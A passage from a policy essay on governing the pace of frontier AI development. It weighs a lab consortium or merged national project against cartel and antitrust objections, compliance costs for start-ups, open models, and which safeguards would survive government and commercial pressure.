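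The other labs would also have to know that one lab had pulled ahead. They would learn this late from public releases, especially if that lab had stopped releasing new models. A consortium could require members to report the abilities of models they use only internally, either to the other members or to a public authority. Reporting to the other members might push the second-place lab to take more risks, as in the race model, so a public authority is probably the better choice.

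The government could still take over a runaway lab by force, unless it had promised investors never to do so or the lab's leaders had won over the officials who would give the order. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council and used to be the White House's AI adviser, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two labs at the frontier. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he calls them a duopoly and notes that they say recursive self-improvement is widening their lead. If he is right, each has only one serious domestic competitor to restrain it, however many labs join a consortium.

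### The charge of a cartel

Critics accuse the leading labs of wanting to produce less, as an ordinary cartel does, and of wanting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, combined these criticisms in September 2026. He said companies were asking for both "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and an antitrust exemption, and that everyone should be deeply suspicious, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, though Amodei had just asked for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety.

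By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Those statements show that the executives approved of pacing, but not that they made a deal.

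Sacks objects more to the rules than to the slowdown. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and pace the frontier, since they were setting it, but to "stop pretending" that they needed permission or a suspension of antitrust law. In August he had compared a body that tests models before release to the office where Americans queue for driving licences, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A queue for testing would hurt small companies more than large ones. If testers can handle two models a month and twelve arrive together, the last developer waits six months. A large lab can sell its older models in the meantime, but a start-up whose only product is awaiting tests has nothing to sell.

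Compliance costs work in a similar way. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column, calls audits a fixed cost that large companies can absorb and start-ups cannot. A $20 million audit costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. The column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. This objection is much weaker if the rules cover only the largest training runs, which few start-ups can afford.

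Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, offers a closer precedent in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for anyone else to join them. The companies whose bonds the agencies rated paid them. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez leaves out that the commission had admitted several more agencies, which then disappeared through mergers. His other example is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and repair.

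A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them or watch how people use them, so a rule that required either would in effect ban open models. In July, Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting to remove competition from open models by treating Chinese ones as stolen goods. He gave the examples of two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that built products on a Chinese open model, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). But BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that most of the biggest AI companies, with the exception of Anthropic, signed an open letter by Nvidia's Jensen Huang in support of open models. Signing the letter commits a company to little, though, and Nvidia has its own interest in open models because it sells chips to anyone who runs them.

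Gomez competes with the labs he criticises, and Sacks speaks for an administration that opposes a slowdown, so both have reasons to exaggerate. Ferguson has less obvious reasons to exaggerate, and he is less sure that competition is in danger. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, he declines to say whether four or five major labs are enough, and says competitive models seem to be getting cheaper to build. He worries more about monopolies in chips and energy. Chip and energy suppliers might restrain a runaway lab, but they could also decide which smaller labs survive.

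The plan for a Standards Authority partly supports the critics' argument. Meta and many open-model developers would be left out at first, so they would not have to comply, but they would have no say in standards that might bind them later. A merger would go much further by shutting every other domestic company out of frontier development, including those that now complain about a cartel.

### The labs' reply

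In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei writes that regulating all American frontier labs is the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Greek technology site Infocom reports that OpenAI has also backed such a law, the FRONTIER Act, which would make labs submit new models to independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for an antitrust waiver, so the labs disagree about the waiver, which is the request that has attracted the most suspicion.

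Sacks's advice to "just do it" would work if the two leading companies were far ahead and trusted each other. With an eight-month lead over everyone else, both could wait three months and stay five months ahead. But Google is probably only a few months behind. Sacks also suggests that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it, but antitrust lawyers would warn them about such an agreement between competitors.

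The reply is a good argument for common rules, but it does not show that the leading labs should write them. Gomez, who also wants rules, told an investment conference that the solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He praised Trump for opposing self-regulation, although Trump had also rejected calls for a slowdown. Some members of Congress have begun work on public rules, including the FRONTIER Act. According to Infocom, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also reportedly drafting a bill in September that would let the Commerce Secretary have new models safety-tested before release.

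Congress could also openly set limits on the pace of AI development, after hearing from small companies and open-model developers. This would meet most of the objections to a cartel and still bind unwilling labs. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

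### Which safeguards would last

A safeguard is more likely to last if someone loses money or power when it fails. Forethought says a merged project's rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

| Safeguard | Who has a selfish reason to defend it | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership of a consortium | Companies that want to join | Publish the criteria and apply them equally |
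| Separate owners and boards | Each lab's shareholders and managers | Leave appointments and ownership alone |
| Compulsory access to near-frontier models | Customers and weaker labs | Set a price and punish a leader that cheats |
| Independent searches for hidden loyalties | Rival labs | Guarantee access and protect whistleblowers |
| Limits on what a merged project may sell or lobby for | Hardly anyone inside the country | Obey its own rules |

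Opening a consortium to new members doesn't guarantee that its founders will lose their dominance. In 2006 Congress made the Securities and Exchange Commission adopt formal criteria for rating agencies, and several more agencies have qualified since, but the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. In an AI consortium, who can vote on standards may therefore matter more than who can join. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends bringing governments and civil society into the process, which would give votes to people who don't sell models. Including them would also slow the consortium, and a government could use its vote to favour its preferred companies.

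Separate boards rely less on the government's goodwill than the other safeguards do. Managers want to keep their jobs and shareholders want their own company to win, so both will resist a competitor or an official who tries to take control. The same self-interest also makes the labs race. A consortium that weakened that self-interest, for example by sharing profits among its members, would make the labs more careful, according to the race model, but it would also give each lab less reason to expose another's misconduct.

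Compulsory access depends on both rivals and officials. The leader would prefer not to comply, and could offer a slow or deliberately weakened version at a price few could pay. Weaker labs, as paying customers, would notice and complain, but only a government could make the leader change its terms. If officials were working with the leader, the complaints would at least warn the public.

Limits on a merged project are the hardest to defend. Forethought suggests restricting its right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. No domestic competitor would lose sales if the project broke these rules, and the government enforcing them would also be the project's closest partner. A ban on making money could backfire, because a project without its own revenue would depend on the government for every budget. That would bring it closer to the executive, while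 another of Forethought's safeguards is meant to keep them apart. Congress could reduce that dependence by approving several years of funding in advance.

Foreign partners could supply some of the self-interest that a national merger lacks. Forethought proposes giving each member of a democratic coalition a fixed share of the votes and requiring the members to renegotiate the project's governance after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. The partners could then demand changes if the leading government had broken its word. They could back up those demands while the project still needed their chipmaking equipment. Once it could build its own, they would have to trust the leading government, like everyone else.
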